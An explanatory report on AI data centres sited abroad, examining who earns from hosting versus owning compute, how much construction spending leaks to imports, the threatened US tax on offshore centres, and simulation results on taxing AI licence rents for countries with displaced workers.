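# AI Data Centres Abroad and Displaced Workers: Does Local Ownership of Compute Change Who Gains?

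## Who hosts AI data centres, who owns them, and why some are moving abroad

An AI data centre is a building or campus that houses the specialised chips companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models, along with the chips' power supply and cooling. The chips' processing capacity is usually called compute. Training creates a model and can occupy a huge cluster of chips for weeks or months. Inference means running a finished model to answer its users.

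The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute in Washington, estimates that almost three-quarters of the world's large AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. It expects the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on clusters during 2026. Companies are also building them in Finland, Mexico, the Persian Gulf and elsewhere. AI is taking over paid work in many countries, and a country that loses jobs this way might hope to recover part of the loss by hosting or owning clusters. Whether it can depends a good deal on which part of the business it hosts or owns.

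### The layers and their owners

Five layers of the business can each have a different owner.

| Layer | What the owner supplies | What the owner charges for |
|---|---|---|
| Land and power | A site, a grid connection, electricity | Sale or lease of land; electricity |
| Building | Halls, cooling, backup power, security | Space and power capacity, leased to tenants |
| Chips | Servers and the processors in them | Hire of machines, often on long contracts |
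| Cloud operator | Software that shares the machines among customers | Computing time and storage |
| AI developer | The trained model | Subscriptions, usage fees, licences |

One company often owns several layers. An opinion article on Latin America in The New Republic distinguishes hyperscale centres from colocation centres. In a hyperscale centre, a cloud or AI company owns both the building and the machines, and uses them for its own workloads. In a colocation centre, the owner leases space and power to tenants, who bring the machines. Equinix and Digital Realty are two large colocation companies. The article objects that these leases shield the technology company from local grievances over water, electricity and land.

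New Zealand has both foreign and local data centre owners. *AI data centre boom*, a comment piece by Dowell from the University of Auckland, describes how Amazon Web Services turned away from a large standalone centre in Auckland and expanded by leasing from local data centre companies. Near Invercargill, the Singapore-based company Datagrid is going ahead with a 78,000-square-metre "AI factory", which should draw up to 280 megawatts, around 6% of national electricity demand. Datagrid expects to serve international AI and cloud companies. New Zealand supplies the land and power for this project, Datagrid supplies the building, and foreign customers will probably supply most of the rest.

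Different governments can also control different layers. *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad* (Deutscher, 2026) cites press reports that Chinese technology firms have been training models in Malaysian data centres, which gets them around American limits on exporting advanced chips to China. Malaysia hosts those machines, but the US government can still restrict them through its controls on chips. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department put new restrictions on overseas AI facilities to curb Chinese access, and at least two chipmakers suspended some shipments in response.

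### Hosting, owning and earning

A country hosts a data centre if the centre is on its territory, whoever owns it. Finland, for example, will host Google's planned centres, although Google will own them. Local ownership means that residents of the host country, or its government, hold the equity. The term is useful only if it specifies what the equity is in. If New Zealanders hold the shares of an Auckland company that leases halls to AWS, they own the building but none of the cloud business inside it.

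This matters because the layers are not equally profitable. A normal return is the profit just high enough to attract investment in a competitive business. If investors can get 8% a year on other projects of similar risk, a data hall that pays 8% earns a normal return. If it paid much more, a competitor could build another next door. Economists use "rent" to mean income above the normal return, earned because something is scarce or protected, rather than payment for leasing a building. A developer whose model no competitor can match may charge far more than it needs to cover its costs and satisfy its investors, and the excess is rent. A plot of land with a large spare grid connection may also earn rent if few such plots exist.

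Gross domestic product (GDP) counts production within a country's borders, while national income counts what the country's residents receive, after payments to foreign owners. In a hypothetical case that ignores wear on the machines, a foreign company's data centre adds €100 million a year to GDP, of which €10 million goes to local staff, €10 million to local taxes and €80 million to the owner abroad. National income then rises by only €20 million, or by less if the staff would have had jobs anyway.

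If residents of the host country now buy half the equity for €500 million, they receive €40 million a year in profit, and national income from the centre rises to €60 million. But the same €500 million invested elsewhere at 8% would also have earned €40 million. The purchase makes residents richer only if the shares pay more than a normal return for their risk. For that to happen, the centre must earn some economic rent, and the seller must not have already charged for it in the price.

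### Why companies are looking abroad

Offshoring compute means placing a data centre abroad when it could have gone in the home country of the company using it. Many foreign centres fall outside this definition. In *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*, Bragg (2026) relays a colleague's point that companies often need centres in several places for reliability, short response times and compliance with laws on where data must stay. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a scoping paper from Brookings, a Washington research institute, distinguishes inference, which works better near users, from training, which depends far less on location. Training is therefore more likely to be offshored.

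In the United States, the companies face local opposition. In a 2026 Gallup poll, 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their local area. In separate polling, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found in June and July that local opposition had risen from 49% to 61% in four months, with majorities of Democrats (nearly 70%), Republicans (54%) and independents (53%) opposed. Both sets of figures come from *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, an analysis by the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington.

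New York's governor signed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale centres in July 2026, and on 3 August the governor of Texas announced a pause until regulators had audited the state's data centres, according to the New Republic. Bragg cites a count by the election site Ballotpedia in which voters favoured limits in 52 of 53 ballot measures on data centres in 13 states through November.

Electricity is the other constraint. A grid connection can take years in some parts of the United States, according to Brookings, and the International Energy Agency estimates that grid constraints could delay around 20% of planned data centre projects. Equipment is also scarce. Imports met 71% of American demand for large power transformers in 2023, and AGSI argues that new White House restrictions on foreign grid components may lengthen the wait. Still, Brookings ranks the United States among the fastest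 countries at getting power to a new site, and the Carnegie Endowment finds that American projects move faster than most elsewhere. Grid delay is therefore a weaker reason to move abroad than it sounds, unless the foreign site already has spare power.

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have money, and their sovereign wealth funds have taken stakes in AI infrastructure, which appeals to developers that rely on private capital. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) advised Washington to keep working with both countries on data centres, with safeguards to stop them from overtaking the United States in compute. The Gulf's obvious drawback is the risk of attack. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three AWS facilities in the Middle East. Latin America offers cheap land, and more than half of its power supply is renewable. Mexico's installed data centre capacity grew by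 142% between 2024 and 2026, according to trade press figures in the New Republic.

Building abroad does not always make permits easier to get. In September 2026 Google announced €13 billion of investment in Finland, which *Finnish town braces for change from Google data centres* (AFP, 2026) describes as its largest ever in Europe. The next month a Finnish regulator told the company to halt work. Google had cleared an estimated 250,000 trees before the environmental review was complete (Hong, 2026, *Google told to halt work on Finnish data centers*).

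### The threatened American tax

US President Donald Trump objected to Google's Finnish plan on Truth Social on 14 September, according to *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (2026), a report on the Russian trade site ServerNews. He wrote that Google had chosen Finland because American permits seemed too difficult, and that he wanted the company to reconsider.

On 20 November Trump went further, telling a White House press conference that American companies would not be allowed to build data centres in other countries. He then said that they could, "but we're going to put a tremendous tax on them". According to Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, his reasons were that the centres and their jobs should stay in the United States and that otherwise "China will take all of them".

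Trump did not give a rate or a starting date, or say which companies would pay, and he said he had not yet told his own officials. Stan (2026), in *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*, found a White House summary that repeated the remarks but no release that day setting out a policy. Bragg points out that the Constitution gives Congress the power to impose federal taxes, and ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026) notes that Democrats had just won control of Congress. A tax would also have to define what it covers, since Deutscher observes that cloud companies' foreign centres hold AI chips beside machines for ordinary computing, and that some of the buildings are older than today's language models.

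News coverage up to early December 2026 shows no bill, order or rate. Congress has got further with the opposite approach, making it easier to build at home. The day before Trump spoke, the Senate passed a bipartisan bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, and sent it to the House (Daly and Cooper, 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*).

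Even so, the threat affects what host countries can expect. A company that could build at home will go abroad only if the foreign site saves it money or time. If the host takes more than that saving in taxes or other charges, it loses the project. An American levy would reduce the saving and leave the host less to bargain for.

### Two claims about who gains

Trump advised American towns to welcome the developers and charge them: "Make them pay you, make them pay your community." Governments abroad reason similarly. In New Zealand, Dowell writes, supporters often present data centres as a source of jobs and investment and a way into the global AI economy, and the government's trade agency has suggested that the country could become an "international data centre hub". On this view, the host has something the companies want, and can gain wages for its builders and technicians, tax revenue and,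 if it or its citizens invest, dividends. Its bargaining position may improve over time, since the companies can't move a building and its grid connection. Brookings considers this a danger for the United States, because host states might gain leverage over American decisions that would be hard to undo.

The rival claim is that most of the value goes to the companies that own the chips and the models, and to their shareholders, wherever the servers are. The New Republic compares data centres in Latin America with the maquiladoras, the assembly plants that American manufacturers built along the Mexican border from the 1960s. Mexico supplied the labour, and the profits went to the United States. The New Republic argues that the region would now supply land, water and electricity instead. Dowell describes a milder case in New Zealand, where local cloud companies struggle to compete with global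 ones on price. They move into finding sites, arranging power and constructing buildings to foreign specifications, while AWS, Microsoft and Google run the platforms.

Much of the disagreement is about bargaining power. Before construction starts, a company can play one country off against another, as the New Republic warns. Once the data centre is built, the company can't move the building, though it can still remove the chips. A host with one of the few sites that have ample electricity can also hold out for more than a host with nothing unusual to offer. Both articles rely on individual cases, and neither calculates how much each party receives.

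Gains can reach residents by four routes:

- wages, first from building the centre and then from running it;
- taxes, together with any payments that a town or state negotiates (Trump spoke of a deal in Louisiana that pays teachers $50,000, without naming it);
- ownership income, meaning dividends and gains in share value that go to residents or to a public fund;
- cheaper or better services, if local firms and public bodies get computing that they could not otherwise have had.

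Brazil's proposed REDATA programme would tie tax breaks to clean energy commitments and reserve 10% of each data centre's processing capacity for the domestic market. Legislators were still debating it in 2026.

### Moving computers and losing jobs

Displacement is the involuntary loss of a job because an employer automates, moves or cuts the work. When AI is the cause, jobs are lost where the work was done, which may be far from any data centre. If an insurer in Dublin replaces 200 claims clerks with an AI service, the model may run in Texas, Finland or Abu Dhabi, and the company selling it may be Californian. Moving that company's servers from Texas to Finland would neither cause nor prevent the dismissals in Dublin. By contrast, when a factory moves abroad, most of its jobs move with the machines.

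If the two events are connected, it is through money. Income from hosting or owning compute could in principle pay for retraining the clerks or replace part of their lost wages, but only if it reaches the country where they live and somebody there passes it on to them. Finnish property tax on the servers would not help the clerks in Dublin, but an Irish public fund with shares in the AI developer might, even if none of the servers were in Ireland.

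## Cost and profit accounts: where data-centre money goes

Most of the cost of building an AI data centre is computer equipment. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), cites two estimates of its share of the capital cost: about 80% from Bank of America and around 70% from the research organisation Epoch AI. Few countries make this equipment, so in most host countries, a foreign company that builds a $10 billion data centre spends most of that money on imports.

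### What a centre costs to build

Economists in Australia have debated the split in some detail. Toohey's *Australia's Data Centre Boom (the Counterview)*, written for the fund manager Yarra Capital Management, estimates the costs of a typical Australian AI data centre. The think tank CEDA (2026) lists the main equipment shares from that estimate. The last row of the table is the remainder after subtracting the other rows.

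| Component | Share of capital cost | Normal origin for an Australian project |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and AI chips | 68% | Abroad |
| Networking equipment | 7% | Abroad |
| Electrical systems | 5% | Abroad |
| Cooling systems | 4% | Abroad |
| The building itself | 2.5% | Mostly local |
| Land, site works, grid connection, design, installation and other items | about 13.5% | Mostly local |

Toohey concludes that imports make up well over 80% of the cost, even on the generous assumption that local firms supply all the steel, site works and grid connection. Land is included in the last row, so it is a minor cost even where good sites are scarce. A land sale also adds almost nothing to GDP, because it only transfers ownership of existing land.

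The brokerage Bernstein attributes a larger share of the cost to power and cooling. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, a news summary of its work, puts mechanical and electrical systems at close to a third of the budget. Generators and turbines account for about 6%, transformers 5%, backup power supplies 4% and cooling 4%. A host country with its own transformer or turbine factories could win some of that business, but Australia buys much of this equipment from international suppliers.

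These estimates agree partly because they share a source. Epoch AI takes its server costs from the industry analysts SemiAnalysis and its construction costs from an index by the consultancy Turner & Townsend. Toohey rescales Epoch's breakdown to Australian prices, and CEDA repeats Toohey's figures.

### The Australian estimate of 70 to 80 dollars

*For every $100 in data centres, $80 leaves Australia almost immediately* (Sydney Morning Herald, April 2026) reports that $70 to $80 of every $100 spent on a hyperscale centre goes abroad almost at once. It draws on modelling by the consultancy Alpha Matica, in which imported computer equipment accounts for $70 to $75 of every $100. Foreign makers of power systems, cooling and generators receive another $12 to $15. That leaves $10 to $15 for real estate, concrete, electricians and project management.

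The parts add up to an outflow of $82 to $90, which is closer to Toohey's figure than the headline range is. The headline range roughly matches the computer equipment alone.

The article also cites Morgan Stanley's estimate that $45 to $55 of every $100 stays in Australia when a colocation company builds the centre. The share is higher because it excludes the machines, which the colocation company's tenants buy abroad. If the tenants' spending is included, a colocation centre full of AI chips should leave Australia with about the same share as a hyperscale one.

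If a company spends A$100 million on foreign servers, investment and imports both rise by A$100 million, and the two cancel out in GDP. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Spotlight* (2026), a note on data centres, reports that rising imports reduced the effect of the investment surge on GDP. The pattern continued in the September quarter, when private business investment rose by 6.6%, partly because of data centres, but imports rose by 3.6% and GDP by only 0.3%, according to the Bureau's *Australian economy grew 0.3% in the September quarter* (2026). In *Australia's data centre boom* (2026), CommBank expects data centres to add around 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth in each of 2026 and 2027.

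Westpac's *Lumps, bumps and technology waves* (2026) is more optimistic. The bank attributes about 0.75 percentage points of March-quarter growth to data centre construction and fit-out, before subtracting imports, and estimates that nearly 40% of this was local value added. That would be about 0.3 points in three months, as much as the whole economy grew according to the latest official figures.

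The two views may describe different things, since Westpac's figure covers everything under construction in one quarter, including halls that have no chips yet. CEDA reports that structures made up about a third of the information and telecommunications industry's investment in 2025-26, a far larger share than in a finished AI centre. But the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Statement on Monetary Policy* (2026) links the quarter's jump in business investment to fit-outs, and notes that much of the equipment came from abroad. Westpac gives no breakdown that would settle this. For a completed centre full of AI chips, the better-supported estimate is that 10% to 20% stays in the country.

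Money spent on imported servers leaves the host country only if it came from there. If Google pays a Taiwanese supplier for servers in Sydney, the money comes from Google's shareholders, and the purchase makes Australians neither richer nor poorer. If an Australian pension fund buys the same servers, Australian savings go abroad, and the fund has to earn them back from customers before the machines wear out.

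### Deloitte's case for hosting

The optimistic case depends on what happens after construction. Deloitte's *Digital infrastructure for the AI age* (2026), which Google commissioned, considers what would happen if Australia added 3.1 gigawatts of AI capacity beyond expected growth. It estimates a total GDP gain of A$134 billion by 2050, in present value at a 7% discount rate, and an average of 14,300 additional jobs.

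According to the Herald article, Deloitte also estimates that each dollar of domestic construction spending generates about three dollars of activity in the wider economy. Even if this multiplier is right, it applies only to the domestic part of the spending. If $15 of every $100 stays in Australia, it produces $45 of activity, and this figure may count the same goods more than once as they pass from supplier to supplier. Deloitte's A$134 billion comes instead from a general equilibrium model, in which labour and capital are limited and a boom in one industry draws them away from others.

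Deloitte doesn't dispute the leakage. In its appendix, it counts A$16.9 million of spending per megawatt and excludes A$45.0 million per megawatt of imports and AI hardware because, it says, this money will not stimulate the Australian economy. The excluded part is 73% of the total, well within the newspaper's range. Multiplying A$16.9 million by 3,100 megawatts gives the report's headline investment figure of A$52 billion. Including the excluded spending would bring the total to about A$192 billion.

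Before discounting, construction accounts for A$26 billion of the roughly A$347 billion projected gain, or about 7%. The largest part comes from higher productivity. Deloitte assumes that becoming a regional hub would raise Australia's annual productivity growth by 0.07 percentage points, which would close the gap between the AI gains expected there and the average for the United States, Britain and Germany. The figure is based on that benchmark, not on a measured effect of data centres. Deloitte calls it "speculative" whether 3.1 gigawatts would be enough to bring these benefits.

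It is also unclear whether the productivity gain needs local servers. Deloitte expects countries without large data centres to adopt AI too, and Westpac notes that data centres and AI services can be in different places. Some uses need servers nearby, but Deloitte does not estimate how much of the gain depends on those uses.

Deloitte's A$134 billion figure is GDP rather than national income. Deloitte assumes that foreigners provide the capital and treats their returns as interest on debt, so Australians would receive less than that amount.

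### Running costs and the Carnegie model

Once a centre opens, its largest cost is depreciation on its chips, which is their purchase price spread over the years they are useful. New Street Research, an investment firm that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, estimates that depreciation on chips and servers is about seven times the cost of electricity. Companies replace this equipment every three to six years.

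On Deloitte's figures, too, a rather small part of the running cost goes to the host's power companies and workers. Energy, water and wages for the extra Australian capacity would cost A$5.9 billion a year, or about A$1.9 million per megawatt. Writing off equipment worth A$45 million per megawatt over four years would cost more than A$11 million per megawatt a year.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to find out how much location matters. It covers a hypothetical 100-megawatt centre in ten countries, filled with Nvidia's GB200 chips. For each year the model takes the revenue from hiring out the chips and subtracts construction, equipment, electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes. It assumes that:

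- an hour on one GB200 initially costs a customer $10, and the price falls as newer chips arrive;
- customers use 70% of the available hours;
- the owner replaces the chips every four years;
- revenue is the same in every country.

The model discounts future cash flows at about 6% a year after inflation. After twelve years, it adds a final value for the business equal to eight times average annual earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation. Under these assumptions, an American centre is worth roughly $10 billion.

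Time to power accounts for most of the difference between countries. A project takes an estimated 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. A one-year delay lowers the value of an American centre by $543 million. Doubling its electricity price would lower it by $441 million, losing typical state tax incentives by $338 million, and a hot climate by only $60 million. Chips cost about the same everywhere, so cheap land and labour affect only a small part of the budget. India has much lower construction costs than the United States but ranks below it because projects there take longer.

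These results also suggest a limit on what a host could charge. The Emirates' advantage over the United States is 3.5%, or about $350 million on a $10 billion centre. If Emirati charges over the life of the centre exceeded that, an American site would be the better choice. If war caused a six-month delay and raised insurance and shipping costs, the Emirates would fall 1.7% behind. The authors advise governments to speed up approvals and ask for something in return, and they think electricity subsidies are probably a waste of money.

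The ranking is fragile. The authors have only moderate to low confidence in their construction times outside the United States, and the estimate for India's grid relies heavily on two projects. The assumption of equal revenue is also shaky. Cloud prices for an older type of chip were within a 10% band in most countries, but South Korea's were 23% higher. In the model, 5% more revenue raises a centre's value by about 8.5%, so a lasting 23% premium would outweigh South Korea's slow construction several times over, though competition from new centres might erode that premium.

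### How profit divides along the chain

Companies usually report profit by line of business and seldom for a single data centre, but estimates of costs and prices give a rough picture of who can earn rent.

The chip designer appears to be in a strong position. In Bernstein's breakdown, the foundries that manufacture chips, the makers of memory and the makers of chip-making equipment each capture about 3% to 4% of a centre's capital cost. Together they capture at most about 12%, while computer equipment accounts for around two-thirds of the cost. Server assembly, networking and other parts make up some of the difference, and much of the rest is probably the chip designer's margin. The buyer pays that margin before the centre opens, whether or not the centre ever makes money.

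A data centre's landlord earns much less than the owner of the chips, but doesn't have to keep buying new machines. Deloitte uses an industry benchmark of A$4.6 million (roughly US$3 million) in annual revenue per megawatt. In the Carnegie model, a new centre takes in nearly $200 million a month per 100 megawatts, or about $24 million a year per megawatt. On Deloitte's benchmark, an owner would need almost ten years to recover A$45 million of equipment per megawatt, even with no running costs. The benchmark makes more sense as income from leasing space and power, with the income from the chips going to somebody else.

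The cloud operator's margins could be wide or thin. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put electricity at under 5% of an American centre's revenue in their main case, and generally under 10%. If equipment depreciation is seven times electricity costs, the two together take less than 40% of revenue in the main case, but could take up to 80% if electricity reached 10%. The rest has to cover buildings, staff, taxes and profit. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also warn that monthly revenue per 100 megawatts could fall from nearly $200 million to tens of millions before the owner replaces the chips.

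These figures exclude the AI developer's profit. If a company runs its own models on its own chips, the Carnegie model counts only the market price of renting the chips as the centre's income. Anything the models earn beyond that belongs to the developer. Toohey expects multinationals to hold the models' intellectual property in the parent company or a low-tax country, and to pay the Australian subsidiary its costs plus a thin margin. He offers no company accounts to support this forecast of profit shifting.

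Owners who borrow to buy chips run the greatest risk of loss. Oracle, for example, has financed its data centres mainly with debt, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Interest on such loans can build up while a finished hall waits for electricity. The largest technology companies pay mostly from profits and can survive a bad year more easily. Landlords are also at risk because a specialised hall earns nothing without a tenant, and Toohey wonders whether OpenAI or Meta will still exist in five or ten years.

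### A $10 billion campus under three owners

A worked example can show how much ownership changes for the host. The figures are illustrative and leave out inflation:

- Chips, servers and networking cost $7.5 billion. Land, building, power and cooling cost $2.5 billion.
- The chips last four years and the building fifteen.
- Customers use the chips 70% of the time and pay an average of $3.5 billion a year.
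- Each year the campus spends $200 million on electricity, $150 million on maintenance and supplies, $50 million on local staff and $50 million on local taxes.
- The owner of the chips pays $292 million a year to the owner of the building, enough to repay the $2.5 billion over fifteen years with an 8% return.

The revenue is an assumption, but a reasonable one. At Deloitte's cost per megawatt, $10 billion buys roughly 240 megawatts of capacity, which would bring in well over $5 billion a year at the Carnegie model's opening prices. The assumed average is lower to allow for falling prices.

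Subtracting electricity, maintenance and supplies from revenue leaves $3.15 billion a year, which is the campus's contribution to GDP whoever owns it. Depreciation is $1.875 billion for the chips and $167 million for the building. The remaining $1.108 billion is income, of which $100 million goes to staff and local government, $125 million to the owner of the building and $883 million to the owner of the chips.

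| Who owns the campus | Annual GDP | Residents' income after depreciation | Gain compared with investing the same money elsewhere at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Foreigners own everything | $3,150 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| (b) Residents own the building | $3,150 million | $225 million | $100 million |
| (c) Residents own the building and chips | $3,150 million | $1,108 million | $594 million |

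When foreigners own the campus, residents receive about 3% of what it adds to GDP. Buying the building more than doubles that income, but residents end up no better off than if they had invested elsewhere, because the building earns only a normal return. Buying the chips does leave them better off than investing elsewhere, provided that they buy the chips at cost and the revenue assumptions hold.

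The chip owner's annual profit depends heavily on those assumptions. The next table shows it for different chip lives and levels of use. The owner needs about $400 million a year to match an 8% return elsewhere.

| Chip life | 50% use | 60% use | 70% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | −$742 million | −$242 million | $258 million |
| Four years | −$117 million | $383 million | $883 million |
| Five years | $258 million | $758 million | $1,258 million |

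The owner loses money when use falls below about 52% if the chips last four years, or about 65% if they last only three. A 25% fall in the rental price hurts the owner as much as a fall in use from 70% to 52%. The five-year row is probably too favourable, since customers would pay less for a chip in its fifth year than the average price assumed here.

If chips last three years and run at 60% use, residents who own everything lose $17 million a year, even after counting wages, taxes and the building's profit. If they own only the building and the tenant keeps paying, they still receive $225 million. Chip owners must also keep buying replacements. Chips that last four years require four purchases over the building's fifteen years, for a total of $30 billion at today's price. A country that wants to own the compute permanently needs either that much capital or a centre profitable enough to pay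 for replacement chips.

### Other businesses and the missing comparison

A data centre's accounts don't record what its customers gain or what its neighbours lose. In *Powering Growth*, written for the consultancy Oxford Economics, Wee (2026) argues that the main benefits of data centres are "catalytic", meaning that reliable connections attract data-heavy firms and operators train technicians who may later work elsewhere. These effects could be larger than the centre's payroll, but Wee doesn't estimate them, and Oxford Economics sells studies that measure such effects for the industry. The Australian Bureau of Statistics also expects any broad productivity gain to come indirectly, depending on how far other industries adopt cloud computing and AI.

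Costs to other businesses are missing too. The Herald article reports that wholesale electricity prices in New South Wales could be 26% higher by 2035 if data centres grow without matching investment in renewable power. Westpac warns that the construction boom competes with other industries for builders and materials. If the economy runs short of capacity, higher interest rates will squeeze household spending and other sectors, because data centre investment hardly responds to interest rates.

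The accounts also leave out what would have happened without the centre. An electrician who works on a data centre in Sydney might otherwise have worked on a hospital, in which case the centre has not added a job. This depends partly on when the centre is built. Toohey expects state governments' road and rail construction to decline from its current peak, which would free more workers for data centres. In the campus example, if the permanent staff could have earned the same wages elsewhere, foreign ownership leaves the host with $50 million a year in local taxes, or half a percent of the investment.

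## Economic models: where the servers stand against who owns the scarce asset

In the $10 billion campus example, the owner of the chips earned much more than a normal return. That excess profit could disappear if competitors added enough chips to push down rental prices, or if AI developers kept a larger share of what customers pay. Two economic models from 2026 make opposite predictions about who gains in the long run. In one, the lasting excess profit goes to the company that owns the AI model, and servers end up earning almost nothing. In the other, AI software becomes so plentiful that nearly all income goes to the owners of computers, robots and other physical capital. A country considering buying servers would want to know which prediction is better founded.

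### Wossnig's simulated economy

Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, simulates a country in which machines gradually take over most work. The simulation contains 2,000 households, a business sector, a government and the rest of the world. Every payment is somebody else's receipt, so money that leaves one account must turn up in another. It works as follows:

1. Businesses produce goods in two clusters. The routine cluster combines routine workers with robots, and the cognitive cluster combines higher-skilled office workers with AI compute.
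2. Machines take over more tasks on a schedule that Wossnig sets in advance. They start with half the tasks in each cluster and end with about 95% of the routine tasks and 99% of the cognitive ones.
3. Investors put money into whichever machines pay better, robots or compute. They keep adding machines until the return, after depreciation, falls to about zero.
4. The foreign company that owns the AI model charges a licence fee equal to a quarter of the value that the cognitive cluster adds.
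5. Businesses deduct the fee from their taxable profit as a cost. The money goes to the foreign owner, who uses it to buy shares in the host country's businesses.

The cognitive cluster produces slightly more than half of output, so the fee comes to 13.1% of output. If the country produces €100 billion a year, the model's owner receives €13.1 billion of it, even after automation is complete.

Servers earn so little in the simulation because anyone can add more of them. Wossnig argues that customers can rent broadly similar chips from many suppliers, whereas few companies have a leading model and a trusted brand. A World Bank working paper by De Freitas, Kerf and colleagues gives some support to the claim about servers, describing cloud computing as changing from a service that differs between firms into a standardised and increasingly commoditised one.

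The normal return in the earlier examples was 8%, though, and real investors would stop buying chips long before it fell to zero. In the simulation, investment continues because households save roughly 15% of their wages and 65% of their capital income whatever the return, and these savings buy more machines. A more cautious reading is that servers eventually earn only a normal return.

### Moving the servers

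Wossnig compares a country with all its AI servers at home to one with only 20% at home. He also models several taxes. The robot tax falls on income from robots. The AI levy falls on AI revenue in the host country, much as a digital services tax would. The withholding tax takes a share of the licence fee before it goes abroad, and the government pays the proceeds to residents.

| Policy | Tax revenue from businesses and AI (% of output) | Foreign share of the country's capital |
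|---|---|---|
| No special taxes, servers at home | 0.0 | 69% |
| No special taxes, 80% of servers abroad | 0.0 | 69% |
| 15% robot tax | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% AI levy | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% withholding tax, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI levy, servers at home | 5.2 | 48% |

Moving the servers abroad changes neither column. Ordinary corporate tax raises almost nothing in either place, because the servers make no profit after depreciation and businesses deduct the licence fee. The robot tax works as intended, because a company can't run a British warehouse with robots in another country, but it doesn't cover the fee. Taxes that do cover the fee also leave the foreign owner with less money to buy shares, so foreign ownership falls.

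A 10% levy on the licence fee alone would raise only 1.3% of output. The AI levy raises 3.7% because it also taxes the value that AI compute adds. That revenue implies a tax base of about 37% of output, so more than half of that base is not rent.

In another test, Wossnig moved the servers abroad in stages while keeping the tax rates fixed. The AI levy raised about 3.7% of output at every stage, and the withholding tax about 3.9%. This result is almost true by definition, because the levy applies to the value of AI services that a country recognises as arising there, which depends on where the customers are. A London law firm pays the same bill whether the model runs in London or Oregon, so the British government can tax the same amount. The result still matters for policy, because a country can use this kind of tax without hosting any servers. Existing digital taxes have narrower bases,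 and treaties usually cap withholding taxes well below 30%.

The table averages periods 250 to 600 of the simulation, while AI starts to spread quickly around period 110. Wossnig's depreciation rates are annual, which suggests that a period is a year and that the averages begin about 140 years after that spread begins. The table therefore leaves out the transition, when Wossnig thinks server location matters more because machines briefly earn high returns that the host can tax. The transition could cover the whole working life of anyone who loses a job to AI today.

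### The comparison that is missing

Wossnig varies where the servers are and who owns the AI model, but never varies server ownership independently of location.

This is because residents, the government and foreigners all hold shares in a single pool of capital that includes both robots and servers, so nobody in the simulation can buy the servers alone. Moving the servers abroad changes only how much of their income the host can tax, not who owns them. The simulation also has no electricity market, regions or construction industry, so it leaves out most of what a town would notice about a new data centre.

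If servers earn only a normal return, local residents who buy them do no better than they would with other investments, as with the building in the campus example. This is an inference from the assumption that anyone can add more servers, and Wossnig has not tested the inference by varying who owns them.

### A resident owner

The simulation does test ownership of the AI model. In the version that resembles the United States, Wossnig makes the model's owner a resident and changes nothing else in the economy. The licence fee then stays in the country as income for domestic shareholders, and foreigners no longer accumulate the country's capital.

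Wealth inequality is higher with a resident owner, however. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every household has the same wealth and 1 when one household has everything, is about 0.60, compared with 0.54 with a foreign owner. The richest tenth of households hold about 47% of wealth instead of 44%. The richest 1% hold about 17% in both cases, because the simulation distributes the fee in proportion to shareholdings and so enriches shareholders in general.

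Inequality among residents is lower under foreign ownership because the biggest winner lives abroad, so the lower figure does not represent a gain for the host. The advantage of a resident owner is that the government can tax their wealth. In the simulation, a 5% wealth tax brings inequality down to about the level found with a foreign owner, while the income stays in the country.

### How much depends on the assumptions

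Wossnig assumes the licence rent rather than estimating it from AI companies' accounts. He bases the one-quarter figure loosely on research that found American firms' markups over marginal cost rose from about 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016. He describes the leading AI developers as loss-making when he wrote in June 2026, so the rent is a forecast about a mature industry. Varying the fee from 10% to 40% of the cognitive cluster's value added did not change the ranking of the taxes, so the ranking is fairly secure if a rent exists, though it matters little otherwise.

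The rent could also be larger. If developers gain pricing power as businesses come to depend on them, the fee roughly doubles to a quarter of output, and foreign ownership of the country's capital reaches 82%. If AI companies also replace whole firms instead of selling services to them, the fee approaches half of output and foreigners end up with nearly everything. Wossnig thinks the rent is more likely to rise than stay constant, and cites AI's growing share of software development work.

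The 69% figure for foreign ownership is much less secure than the tax ranking. In the main version of the simulation, the host country has no foreign trade in goods, so a foreign owner can't take its licence income home as goods and buys shares instead. When Wossnig lets the owner take all of the income out as goods, foreign ownership falls to zero. The host still loses, because less money goes into new capital and output falls to between 70% and 75% of its previous level. He treats half as a plausible proportion of the income to leave as goods.

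Foreign owners may also respond to the tax by offering less AI in the host country as their after-tax income falls. In that case, output drops to about 78% of the untaxed level, while tax revenue stays about the same as a share of output. The lost output would far exceed the revenue, which is only 4% of output. Wossnig calls the size of the effect illustrative because the simulation magnifies any lasting loss, and he caps the loss in each period to keep it credible.

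The developer can't escape the levy by moving its servers, but it can shift profits by booking part of the licence fee through a subsidiary in a low-tax country. With the robot tax, levy and withholding tax all in force, greater freedom to shift profits lowers revenue from 7.6% to 5.3% of output and raises foreign ownership from 34% to 48%. A host country therefore needs rules on where companies book their AI income more than rules on where they put their servers.

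Competition could remove the rent without any tax. If open-weight models, which anyone may download and run on their own computers, become as good as closed ones, developers can't charge much above cost, and in the simulation foreign ownership falls from 69% towards zero. The government then has little rent to tax. The money returns partly to cognitive workers as wages and partly to the owners of AI compute, so such models would make owning servers somewhat more attractive. There are already signs of this competition. Wossnig reports that by early 2026 Chinese open-weight models led the download charts and had overtaken American models in use on at least one platform.

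### An income equation with two foreign shares

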